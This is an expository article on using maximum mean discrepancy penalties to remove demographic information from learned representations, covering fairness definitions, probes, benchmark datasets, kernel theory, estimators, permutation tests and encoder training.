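# Maximum mean discrepancy penalties for removing demographic information from learned representations

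## What does it mean to remove demographic information from a representation?

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty is a term in the loss, the number that a machine learning model is trained to minimize. The penalty measures how differently the model's internal representations are distributed in two groups of people, such as men and women, so minimizing it pushes the two distributions together. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use it to keep predictions based on those representations from depending on group membership.

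Consider a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. For each applicant, the bank has an input x (income, job, postcode, past debts) and a sensitive attribute a, the group label (sex, race or age band) whose influence it wants to remove. For past borrowers, it also knows the outcome y, whether they repaid. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns x into a vector z, called the representation, and a classifier predicts y from z. Removing demographic information means training the encoder so that z contains as little information about a as possible while remaining useful for predicting y.

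### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the attribute *a* from the input rarely works, because other inputs carry the same information. For example, postcode correlates with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024, *10 Years of Fair Representations*). Inputs that are only weakly correlated with *a* can also reveal it when combined. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female when they wrote. We can infer almost nothing about a person's sex from one such correlation, but a browsing history contains many that can be used together.

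Many weak clues can together reveal a person's group. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and n unrelated inputs each follow a bell curve in both groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess of a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1 √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% for one input, 84% for a hundred and about 98% for four hundred. If group membership helps to predict y, a model trained without the group column will recover it from the other inputs, and can end up as essentially the same classifier as one trained with the column.

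### Two definitions of fairness, with numbers

Suppose the bank tests a classifier on 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. All the counts are invented. The last row gives results for a second classifier, which predicts each borrower's age band from z.

| | 25 or over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 700 | 300 |
| Repaid | 350 | 90 |
| Repaid, and the classifier approves | 280 | 72 |
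| Did not repay, but the classifier approves | 70 | 42 |
| Approved in total | 350 | 114 |
| Second classifier guesses "under 25" | 280 | 225 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, which is 50% for the older borrowers and 30% for the younger. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people predicted positive. The classifier approves 50% of the older group and 38% of the younger, so the gap is 12 percentage points. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero.

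Equalized odds instead requires equal true positive rates (the share approved among those who repaid) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who did not). Here both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Under equalized odds, the parity gap equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates, which here is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When base rates differ, only a classifier that does no better than chance can meet both conditions, and for the same reason demographic parity limits accuracy.

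Neither definition settles what is fair. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. It satisfies demographic parity, but the people it chose carelessly will later seem to prove that their group performs worse. The company would violate equalized odds, but that definition treats the recorded outcome y as correct, which is a problem when y itself reflects unequal treatment.

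### What independence guarantees

The target for the encoder is independence: the distribution of z is exactly the same in every group. Any classifier h that uses only z approves the people whose z falls in some set S. If z is independent of a, then

P(h(z) = 1 | a = 0) = P(z ∈ S | a = 0)
= P(z ∈ S | a = 1) = P(h(z) = 1 | a = 1).

The second line follows from the first by independence, and the equality of the first and last expressions is demographic parity. The proof holds for any h, regardless of how it was built or which outcome it predicts.

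The converse also holds. A classifier can accept any set S of values of z, so if every classifier on z satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' distributions of z must agree on every set, which means z is independent of a. Independence doesn't guarantee demographic parity if the classifier also sees x or a, or applies a different threshold to each group. It also doesn't guarantee equalized odds, because two groups can have the same distribution of z overall but different distributions among the people who repaid.

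### One classifier, or every classifier

There are two reasons to want such an encoder. A bank, for example, may only want its own loan decisions to be fair, or it may want a representation that it can give other people to train their own classifiers on. Cerrato and colleagues call the first goal fair allocation and the second invariant representations.

The second has been part of the field from the start. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an impartial party that encodes everyone's data, and vendors who see only the encoded version and build whatever classifiers they want. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that nobody knows third parties' objectives in advance.

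The second goal is much harder. For one known classifier, it is enough that the classifier makes no use of whatever z reveals about the sensitive attribute a. One coordinate of z could be an exact copy of a, and a classifier that gave that coordinate zero weight could still approve both groups at the same rate. But another user's classifier could use that coordinate, so once the encoder cannot control the set S, z must be independent of a. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2022) states the same requirement in terms of kernels, the similarity functions that MMD uses. Ideally, no kernel can distinguish the groups using z, which is a stronger condition than requiring that one particular kernel cannot.

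A representation is also harder to check than a single classifier. The bank can measure the parity gap of its own classifier with a table like the one above, but nobody can test every classifier that a stranger might train on the representation. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that users may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones used to hide it.

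If the first goal is enough, there is less reason to learn a representation at all. Cerrato and colleagues argue that simpler and better understood methods already give fair allocations, and that adjusting a finished classifier's outputs is provably optimal where the law and the setting allow a decision-maker to use *a* directly. On their view, the main advantage of fair representations is that they remain safe when other people use them. That seems right, and it makes independence the proper standard for an MMD penalty, even in experiments that report only the fairness of a single classifier.

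### Probes, and how to read their scores

To test whether z is independent of a, researchers freeze the encoder and then train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a from z. Leakage is any information about a that can still be recovered from z. The second classifier in the table is a probe that correctly labels 420 of the 700 older borrowers and 225 of the 300 younger ones, for an accuracy of 64.5%.

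Whether that accuracy is high depends on the sizes of the groups. Someone who had never seen z could answer "25 or over" every time and be right for 70% of borrowers. The probe does not beat that baseline, but z does carry information about age, since about 45% of the people the probe labels "under 25" really are under 25, against 15% of the rest. Accuracy does not reveal this because older borrowers are the majority in both groups. A probe trained only for accuracy could do no better with this split than to ignore it and score 70%.

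Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the probe's accuracy within each group, which here gives (60% + 75%) / 2 = 67.5%. A guess that ignores z gets 50%, whatever the group sizes. Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Its chance level is also 50%.

Balanced accuracy is also directly relevant to the second goal, because a probe is itself a classifier on z and so has a parity gap. It labels 75% of the younger group and 40% of the older group "under 25", a gap of 35 points. For two groups, this gap always equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 100%. A lender who approved only the people the probe labels as older would therefore have the same 35-point gap, nearly three times that of the bank's own classifier. Chouldechova and Roth credit earlier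 work with the general link between a decision rule's disparity and its balanced error as a predictor of the sensitive attribute.

If a probe can predict the demographic attribute from the representation better than chance on fresh data, the representation still contains demographic information. A probe's failure does not prove that the information is gone, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

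### The datasets

Most experiments on these penalties use the same few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed research on algorithmic fairness and found Adult in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

- Adult comes from a US population survey of March 1994; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex.
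- COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014 by a commercial risk assessment tool of that name; the task is to predict re-arrest within two years, and the sensitive attribute is usually race.
- German Credit describes 1,000 people who took loans from a German bank between 1973 and 1975; the task is to separate good credit risks from bad, with age or sex as the sensitive attribute.
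- Heritage Health holds 147,473 patients; the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient is over 65.

Fabris and colleagues found problems with all three datasets they examined closely. The $50,000 threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and measured fairness is sensitive to it. The labels in COMPAS record arrests rather than offences, so a classifier with equalized odds on COMPAS has equal error rates only for predicting arrests. The worst case is German Credit, where one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so it doesn't reliably identify an applicant's sex. Many papers have still used sex as the sensitive attribute in this dataset, and those results deserve very little weight.

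### Where the method came from

Zemel and colleagues trained an encoder without MMD. It used a set of prototypes, points v_k in the input space, and gave each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, proportional to exp(−d(x, v_k)), where d is a distance. Training minimised a weighted sum of the error in predicting y, the error in reconstructing x from the prototypes, and a parity term. The parity term was the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to that prototype.

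This worked very well by its own measure. On the Adult test data, the largest remaining difference for any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also trained an early form of probe, and its accuracy moved much closer to 50% on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health. They treated 50% as the floor, which is right for plain accuracy only when the groups are equal in size. To imitate a second vendor, they then used the Adult representation for a new task, predicting a person's age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor on the raw inputs, and the parity gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

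The parity term's weakness is that it compares only group averages. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every man belongs to the first with probability 0.5, while half the women belong to it with probability 1 and half with probability 0. The group averages are identical and the parity term is zero, yet anyone who sees the probabilities can tell every man from every woman. A linear predictor cannot exploit this, because its average output in a group depends only on the group's average probabilities. The age experiment used a linear predictor, so its good result was nearly guaranteed and is little evidence of what would happen with other kinds of predictor. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) raised this objection. On the Adult dataset, its random forest, a non-linear probe made of many decision trees, found information about the sensitive attribute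 that the prototype method had failed to remove.

MMD can compare whole distributions. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014), in *Learning unbiased features*, applied it as a penalty on a hidden layer of a neural network, though the attributes they removed were not demographic. In one experiment, the network had to recognise 38 people from photographs taken under five lighting conditions, and the penalty made the representations from those conditions more similar. Accuracy on test images rose from 72% to about 82% with a Gaussian kernel, and to 78% with a linear kernel, which compares only averages. These are best-case figures because Li and colleagues had no validation set and reported the best result on the test images.

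In another experiment, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on handwritten digits. They then trained a classifier, or probe, to predict from the compressed version whether an image was clean or noisy. It was right 78.6% of the time for an ordinary autoencoder and 61.1% of the time for one trained with the MMD penalty. Chance was 50%, because every clean image had one noisy copy, so the penalised representation still carried some information about whether an image was noisy.

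Removing demographic attributes may not improve predictions the way removing lighting improved face recognition. Lighting is irrelevant to who a person is, so a network loses nothing by discarding it. A year after the face recognition work, Louizos and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to datasets where the demographic attribute a is correlated with the label y, as sex is with income in Adult and age is with hospital stays in Heritage Health. An encoder that removes a from these data also removes some of the information that predicts y.

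## How does maximum mean discrepancy measure the difference between two groups?

MMD is the distance between two groups' average positions after a kernel maps each person's representation into a space with far more coordinates. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for example whether two laboratories' measurements of the same tissue can be analysed together. When MMD is used as a fairness penalty, training changes the encoder until little detectable difference remains between the groups.

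In this section, x and y are any two points in the representation space, not the bank's input and outcome. P and Q are the distributions of z in the first and second groups. X and X′ are the representations of two people drawn independently from the first group, and Y and Y′ are those of two people drawn independently from the second. E is the average over such draws.

### From averages to kernels

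The simplest way to compare the groups is by their means, E[X] and E[Y]. This misses every difference that leaves the mean unchanged, as in the earlier example with two prototypes, where every man was at 0.5 and the women were split evenly between 0 and 1.

Comparing the means of more features can detect more differences. Let φ(x) = (x, x²). The average of x² is 0.25 for the men and 0.5 for the women, so the groups' average positions are now 0.25 apart. But these two features still miss some differences. Suppose half the first group is at −1 and half at 1, while three quarters of the second group is at 0, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at 2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, yet a classifier that approves anyone near 0 would approve nobody in the first group and 75% of the second. Adding x⁴ as a feature would distinguish these two groups, but for any finite list of features,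 there are two different distributions with the same average for every feature.

A kernel makes it possible to use an infinite list. It is a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), meaning the sum of the products of their coordinates. For φ(x) = (x, x²), the kernel is xy + x²y². For the RBF kernel in one dimension, expanding the square and writing exp(xy/σ²) as a power series gives

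exp(−(x − y)² / (2σ²)) = Σₙ φₙ(x) φₙ(y), where φₙ(x) = exp(−x² / (2σ²)) (x/σ)ⁿ / √(n!)

and n runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. A single exponential therefore gives the inner product of two infinitely long vectors, and nobody has to write the vectors down. Not every measure of similarity works this way. The function must be symmetric and positive definite: for any points xᵢ and any weights cᵢ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not be negative.

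The average position of a group, μ_P = E[φ(X)], is its mean embedding. MMD is the length of μ_P − μ_Q, and its square expands like any squared distance:

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩
= E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The second line holds because the inner product of two averages equals the average inner product over independent pairs, which is why the formula includes a second person X′ from the same group. Squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. This formula uses only kernel values, so we don't have to compute the infinite vectors.

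### The function with the largest difference in means

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from another way to write the same distance. A kernel's feature space is also a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function f in it is a weighted combination of the features, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and its norm ‖f‖ is the length of the vector of weights. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

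E f(X) − E f(Y) = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|E f(X) − E f(Y)| ≤ ‖f‖ × MMD.

The two sides are equal when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. MMD is therefore the largest difference in means that any function of norm at most 1 can produce. The function that attains it, the witness function, is proportional to

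f*(t) = E k(X, t) − E k(Y, t),

the average similarity of the point t to the first group minus its average similarity to the second. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution (a sharper peak with heavier tails), both with mean 0 and variance 1. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

The limit on the norm is essential. If f could be any function with values between −1 and 1, it could equal 1 at every sampled point of the first group and −1 at every sampled point of the second, so almost any two samples would look completely different. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, note that this version, the total variation distance, cannot in general be estimated by substituting samples for the distributions, whereas MMD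 can. With an RBF kernel, functions that change rapidly have large norms, so the limit favours smooth ones.

Suppose a lender's credit score is a function of z with norm 2, and the MMD between the groups is 0.05. By the inequality, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.1. *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Briol, Gessner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound for numerical integration, where it limits the error from replacing an integral with a weighted sum over a few points.

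But approvals use a hard cut-off that jumps from 0 to 1, and the RBF kernel's space contains no function with a jump. The space does contain smooth approximations to the cut-off, but their norms grow as they get steeper, which weakens the bound. A small MMD therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a small demographic parity gap.

### Characteristic kernels and "matching all moments"

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The linear kernel xy is not characteristic, because its squared MMD is (E[X] − E[Y])², which is zero whenever the means are equal. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic either, because it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth power. One such pair is the group at −1 and 1 and the group at −2, 0 and 2.

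The RBF kernel is characteristic, and Fourier analysis shows why. For kernels that depend only on x − y, Sriperumbudur and colleagues write the squared MMD, here in one dimension, as

MMD² = ∫ |ψ_P(ω) − ψ_Q(ω)|² w(ω) dω.

Here ψ_P(ω) = E[exp(iωX)] is the characteristic function of P, which determines P, and w is the kernel's Fourier transform, scaled to weight each frequency ω. For the RBF kernel, w is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/σ, which is positive at every frequency. If P and Q differ, their characteristic functions differ over some range of frequencies, so the integral is positive. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when w gives some weight to every range of frequencies. With such a kernel, the mean embedding keeps all the information in the distribution. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) describe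 the embedding as lossless under mild conditions in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*.

This guarantee applies only when the MMD is exactly zero. The weight w is tiny at high frequencies, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD if they differ only in fine detail.

People often say that an RBF penalty "matches all moments", the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. The phrase comes from the power series above, where each feature is a power of x multiplied by exp(−x² / (2σ²)). If MMD is exactly zero, the distributions are identical, so every moment that exists is equal. This is stronger than matching moments, since some pairs of different distributions share all of them. (The log-normal distribution has such partners.)

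Two groups can, however, have a small MMD even when their moments are far apart. Suppose the first group follows a standard bell curve, and the second is the same except that 1% of its members sit at z = 100. The means differ by 1, which is one standard deviation of the first group. But the groups' embeddings are only 1% as far apart as the embeddings of the bell curve and the point 100, so squared MMD is 0.01² times the squared MMD between those two, or 0.00016 with σ = 1. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) notes that, in general, when a fraction ε of a population comes from a different distribution, squared MMD shrinks with ε² while the witness function shrinks only with ε. A penalty on squared MMD therefore puts very little pressure on the encoder to hide a small, unusual part of a group.

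### Estimating MMD from samples

In practice, the distributions are unknown and there are only samples, x₁ to x_m from one group and y₁ to y_n from the other. The biased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The biased estimate of squared MMD is the squared distance between the two samples' average positions, so it is never negative. Its within-group sums include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1 for an RBF kernel, so on average the estimate is too large by (1 − E k(X, X′))/m + (1 − E k(Y, Y′))/n.

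The unbiased estimator leaves out the pairs with i = j:

MMD²_u = (1/(m(m−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The unbiased estimator averages to the true squared MMD over repeated samples. When the two groups have the same distribution, that average is zero, so some estimates must be negative. The biased and unbiased estimators both need a kernel value for every pair of people, so computation grows with the square of the sample size. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster version that uses each person in only one set of comparisons, but its estimates are noisier.

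For example, suppose the first group has representations 0, 1 and 2, the second has 3, 4 and 5, and σ = 1. The kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so its value is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at 1, 0.135 at 2, 0.011 at 3 and almost 0 at larger distances.

| k(x, y) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **1** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
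| **2** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| **3** | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **4** | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| **5** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

The top-left block of nine values holds the similarities within the first group, and the bottom-right block those within the second. Each has an average of 0.633. The top-right block holds the similarities between the groups, with an average of 0.101. The biased estimate is therefore

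0.633 + 0.633 − 2 × 0.101 = 1.063.

Without the 1s on the diagonal, each within-group average falls to 0.449, and the unbiased estimate is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696. With only three people per group, comparing each person with themselves accounts for about a third of the biased estimate.

The witness function gives the same answer. Its value at the point 0 is 0.577, the average of the first three entries in the top row minus the average of the last three. At 1 and 2 it is 0.689 and 0.330. The average over the first group is 0.532 and, by symmetry, the average over the second is −0.532. The difference is 1.063, the biased estimate of squared MMD. Dividing the witness by its norm, √1.063 = 1.031, gives a function of norm 1 whose group means differ by 1.031, which is the MMD.

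### From an estimate to a test

An estimate of 0.696 means little without knowing what values chance would produce. A permutation test finds out by shuffling the group labels. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute the MMD estimate for the real groups.
2. Pool everyone, shuffle, call the first m people the first group and the rest the second, and compute the estimate again.
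3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and take as the threshold a value that only a small share of the shuffled estimates exceed, usually 5%.
4. Conclude that the groups differ if the real estimate is above the threshold.

If P and Q are the same, the labels are arbitrary and the real labeling is equivalent to another random shuffle, so the test wrongly finds a difference at most about 5% of the time. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists permutation and the wild bootstrap, which randomly reweights the data instead of shuffling it, as common ways to set the threshold.

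In the worked example, there are 20 ways to label three of the six points as the first group. The real labelling gives the largest estimate, and swapping the two groups gives the same value. A random labelling would therefore match the real result 10% of the time (2 out of 20), so a test at the 5% level cannot reject the hypothesis that the groups have the same distribution, even though they don't overlap.

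With a characteristic kernel, the test will eventually detect any fixed difference as the sample grows. But Gretton and colleagues show that no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a given sample size. In their example, m² points are drawn from P, and Q is the distribution that picks one of those points at random. A sample of m points from Q has no repeats with probability above 60%, and without repeats it can't be distinguished from a sample from P. An encoder that passes an MMD test may therefore still leak demographic information, just like one that defeats a probe.

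### The exact value for two bell curves

When both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, MMD has an exact formula. Let P be N(0, s²) and Q be N(d, s²), so that the means are d apart and both standard deviations are s. The derivation needs one standard integral: if D follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, then

E exp(−D² / (2σ²)) = (σ / √(σ² + v)) exp(−m² / (2(σ² + v))).

The difference between two people from the same group has mean 0 and variance 2s². Between two people from different groups, the variance is again 2s² but the mean is d or −d. Substituting these into the three terms of squared MMD gives

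MMD² = (2σ / √(σ² + 2s²)) × (1 − exp(−d² / (2(σ² + 2s²)))).

The next table lists values of this expression for σ = s = 1. The last column is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, the largest demographic parity gap that any classifier on z could have. A classifier reaches this gap with a cut-off halfway between the two means.

| Distance between means, d | MMD² | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 8 points |
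| 0.5 | 0.047 | 20 points |
| 1 | 0.177 | 38 points |
| 2 | 0.562 | 68 points |
| 4 | 1.074 | 95 points |

For small d, squared MMD grows with d², while the largest possible gap grows with d. Cutting the distance from 1 to 0.2 therefore reduces squared MMD by about 96% but the gap by only 79%. For large d, squared MMD levels off at 1.155 because the similarity between the groups is already close to zero.

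Real representations have many coordinates. In the general formula derived by Reddi and colleagues, if r coordinates have equal, independent spread, only the first factor of the formula above changes, becoming 2(σ / √(σ² + 2s²))ʳ. Suppose the groups are one standard deviation apart on one coordinate and identical on nine others. With σ = 1, including the nine identical coordinates reduces squared MMD from 0.177 to 0.0013, although a classifier that uses only the first coordinate can still have a parity gap of 38 points. A larger bandwidth lessens this effect, but Reddi and colleagues calculated that for a fixed distance between the means, squared MMD shrinks roughly as 1/r even at the best bandwidth.

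## How is the penalty added to the training of an encoder?

In its simplest form, the method adds squared MMD to the loss that the model would minimise anyway:

L = (average error in predicting y from z) + λ × MMD²(Z₀, Z₁).

Here x and y are again a person's input and outcome, and Z₀ and Z₁ are the representations of the people in groups 0 and 1. The penalty weight λ determines how much prediction error training will accept in exchange for a smaller MMD. Training proceeds in batches, small random subsets of the data, and each step goes as follows:

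1. Draw a batch of B people, with inputs xᵢ, outcomes yᵢ and group labels aᵢ.
2. Encode each person: zᵢ = encoder(xᵢ).
3. Predict each outcome from zᵢ and average the errors. Call the result T.
4. Split the representations by group, giving m people in group 0 and n in group 1.
5. Fill in the kernel table: K[i, j] = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2σ²)) for every pair.
6. Compute M = (average of K within group 0) + (average within group 1) − 2 × (average between groups).
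7. Set L = T + λM.
8. Backpropagate: compute the derivative of L with respect to every parameter of the encoder and the classifier, and move each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L.

Only step 4 uses the group labels, so the bank needs to know each borrower's group during training, but not when it later encodes a new applicant.

The same method can train networks that generate images, with real images as one group and generated images as the other. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) proposed this in *Generative Moment Matching Networks* as an easier alternative to adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the two groups while the first learns to make them harder to distinguish. MMD replaces the second network with a fixed formula, which leaves only one loss to minimise.

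### How the penalty moves a single point

Step 8 first finds how M changes with each zᵢ. For a person i in group 0 and the biased estimator, gradient descent on M moves zᵢ in the direction

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups' representations is multiplied by a weight and added to the encoder's task loss. Suppose a batch has m representations from group 0 and n from group 1, and the kernel is Gaussian, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2σ²)). The negative gradient of the squared MMD with respect to a group 0 representation zᵢ is then (2 / (mnσ²)) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)(zⱼ − zᵢ), summed over group 1, minus (2 / (m²σ²)) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)(zⱼ − zᵢ), summed over group 0. The first term moves zᵢ toward the representations in group 1, and the second moves it away from the others in group 0.

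The first line pulls zᵢ towards the members of the other group, and the second pushes it away from the members of its own. The strength of each pull or push is the distance between the two points multiplied by their kernel value. This product is greatest when the points are σ apart.

In the earlier example, group 0 was at 0, 1 and 2, group 1 was at 3, 4 and 5, and σ was 1. The moves for group 0 are as follows, where a positive number means a move towards group 1.

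| Point | Pull from group 1 | Push from group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | −0.195 | −0.187 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.195 | 0.397 |

The point at 0 moves away from group 1 because its own group repels it and group 1 is too far away to attract it much. With σ = 3, it would move towards group 1 instead. The witness function gives the same directions, because points in group 0 always move down its slope and points in group 1 move up. Here the witness rises from 0.577 at 0 to 0.689 at 1, so the point at 0 moves left.

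Each encoder parameter affects everyone's representation, so the encoder cannot move one person's representation independently of the others. For each parameter, backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the penalty with respect to each person's representation z by the effect of the parameter on that z, then adds up the results. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015) sets out this chain rule for image generators, where the real images are fixed and only the generated points move, whereas training a fair encoder moves the representations of both groups.

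Squared MMD flattens out near zero, so it penalises small differences between the groups only weakly. Suppose that leaving a small distance d between the groups lowers the prediction error by gd, and that squared MMD is about cd². With a penalty weight of λ, the penalty plus the change in error is λcd² − gd, which is lowest at d = g / (2λc). This is above zero for any finite λ. Penalising MMD itself would give λ√c d − gd, which is lowest at d = 0 once λ√c exceeds g. Li and colleagues got better results for their image generators with the square root. However, the square root cannot be used with the unbiased estimator of squared MMD, because its values are sometimes negative.

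### Batches with few members of one group

Step 6 fails if a batch contains nobody from one of the groups, and the unbiased estimator needs at least two people from each. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which uses an MMD penalty, trains with batches of 64. At that size, about 1% of batches will contain fewer than two members of a group that makes up 10% of the data, and about 16% will for a group that makes up 5%.

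The biased estimator also tends to overestimate squared MMD when a batch contains few people from one group. Suppose both groups follow the same standard normal distribution and the kernel bandwidth σ is 1, so the true MMD is zero. The biased estimate of squared MMD then averages 0.017 when the batch holds 50 people from each group, and 0.089 when it holds 95 from one and 5 from the other. The second value is about as large as the true squared MMD between two groups whose means are 0.7 standard deviations apart.

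The bias also affects the gradient. Minimizing the penalty pushes each person's representation away from others in the same group and pulls it toward the other group. The biased estimator divides the push by m², although each person has only m − 1 fellow members, so the push is (m − 1)/m times as strong as in the unbiased estimator, or four fifths as strong for a group of five. The pull is the same in both. An encoder can therefore lower the biased penalty by bunching a small group together, even when the groups already match.

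Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, in *Metrizing Fairness*, remove the bias by adding people to a batch until it has at least two from each group, and then using the unbiased estimator. This creates a new bias in the prediction error, because every extended batch ends with a member of the scarce group. To correct it, they count the two scarce members of an extended batch as one person when averaging the errors. With both corrections, the gradient from a batch equals, on average, the gradient for the whole population. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges, in expectation, to a point where the gradient is zero, though this point may not give the best encoder.

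Rychener and colleagues applied their penalty to predictions instead of representations, but the argument also holds when the network outputs more than one number. The penalty must be squared MMD, because the square root of an unbiased estimate is biased. In their experiments on COMPAS, training took 10 seconds, compared with 38 minutes for a rival method that computed each gradient from the full dataset. The two methods achieved almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The rival method also used a different distance between groups, so training on batches may not explain the whole difference in speed.

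A simpler remedy is to draw equal numbers from each group, as *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) does when training a synthetic data generator. Balanced batches do not distort an MMD penalty, because the penalty averages within each group. The prediction errors still need reweighting, or the encoder will learn to predict as if the groups were equally large in the population. Other fairness penalties face the same problem. *MIFair* (2026), which penalises mutual information, warns that its estimates are reliable only if each batch covers the groups adequately.

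### More than two groups

With K groups, comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 penalties, or 45 for ten groups. In the face recognition experiment described earlier, which had five lighting conditions, Li and colleagues instead compared each group with the pooled data:

Σₖ MMD²(Zₖ, Z), where Z holds the representations of all groups together.

This takes only K comparisons. With a characteristic kernel and exact distributions, the penalty is zero only if all the groups have the same distribution. Louizos and colleagues adopted the same formula for attributes with more than two values.

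The pooled data include every group, so large groups always look close to the pool. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the MMD between the large group and the pool is a tenth of the MMD between the two groups, and the MMD between the small group and the pool is nine tenths of it.

### Random Fourier features

The kernel table in step 5 has B² entries, so doubling the batch quadruples the work. Louizos and colleagues avoided the table with random Fourier features, a short list of random cosines that approximates the kernel's infinite feature vector. The method relies on the fact that the RBF kernel is an average of cosines:

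k(z, z′) = E cos(ω · (z − z′)),

where each coordinate of ω comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. This is the same bell curve that weighted the frequencies in the Fourier formula for MMD. Draw D such vectors ωⱼ, and for each one a random shift bⱼ between 0 and 2π. The features are

ψⱼ(z) = √(2/D) cos(ωⱼ · z + bⱼ).

The product of two people's jth features is 1/D times the sum of cos(ωⱼ · (z − z′)) and cos(ωⱼ · (z + z′) + 2bⱼ), since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The first term averages to the kernel, and the second averages to zero because the shift bⱼ is random. The sum of these products over all D features is therefore close to k(z, z′) when D is large. This means the squared distance between the two groups' average feature vectors estimates squared MMD.

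For a batch of B people and D random features, the number of cosines is B × D, so it grows only in proportion to the batch. Louizos and colleagues used 500 features and described the method as typically much faster than computing the full table. This is true for large batches, but their batches had only 100 people. With 50 coordinates in z, computing the features takes about 100 × 50 × 500 = 2.5 million multiplications, while the table takes about 100 × 100 × 50 = 0.5 million. By this count, random features save work only when the batch is larger than the number of features.

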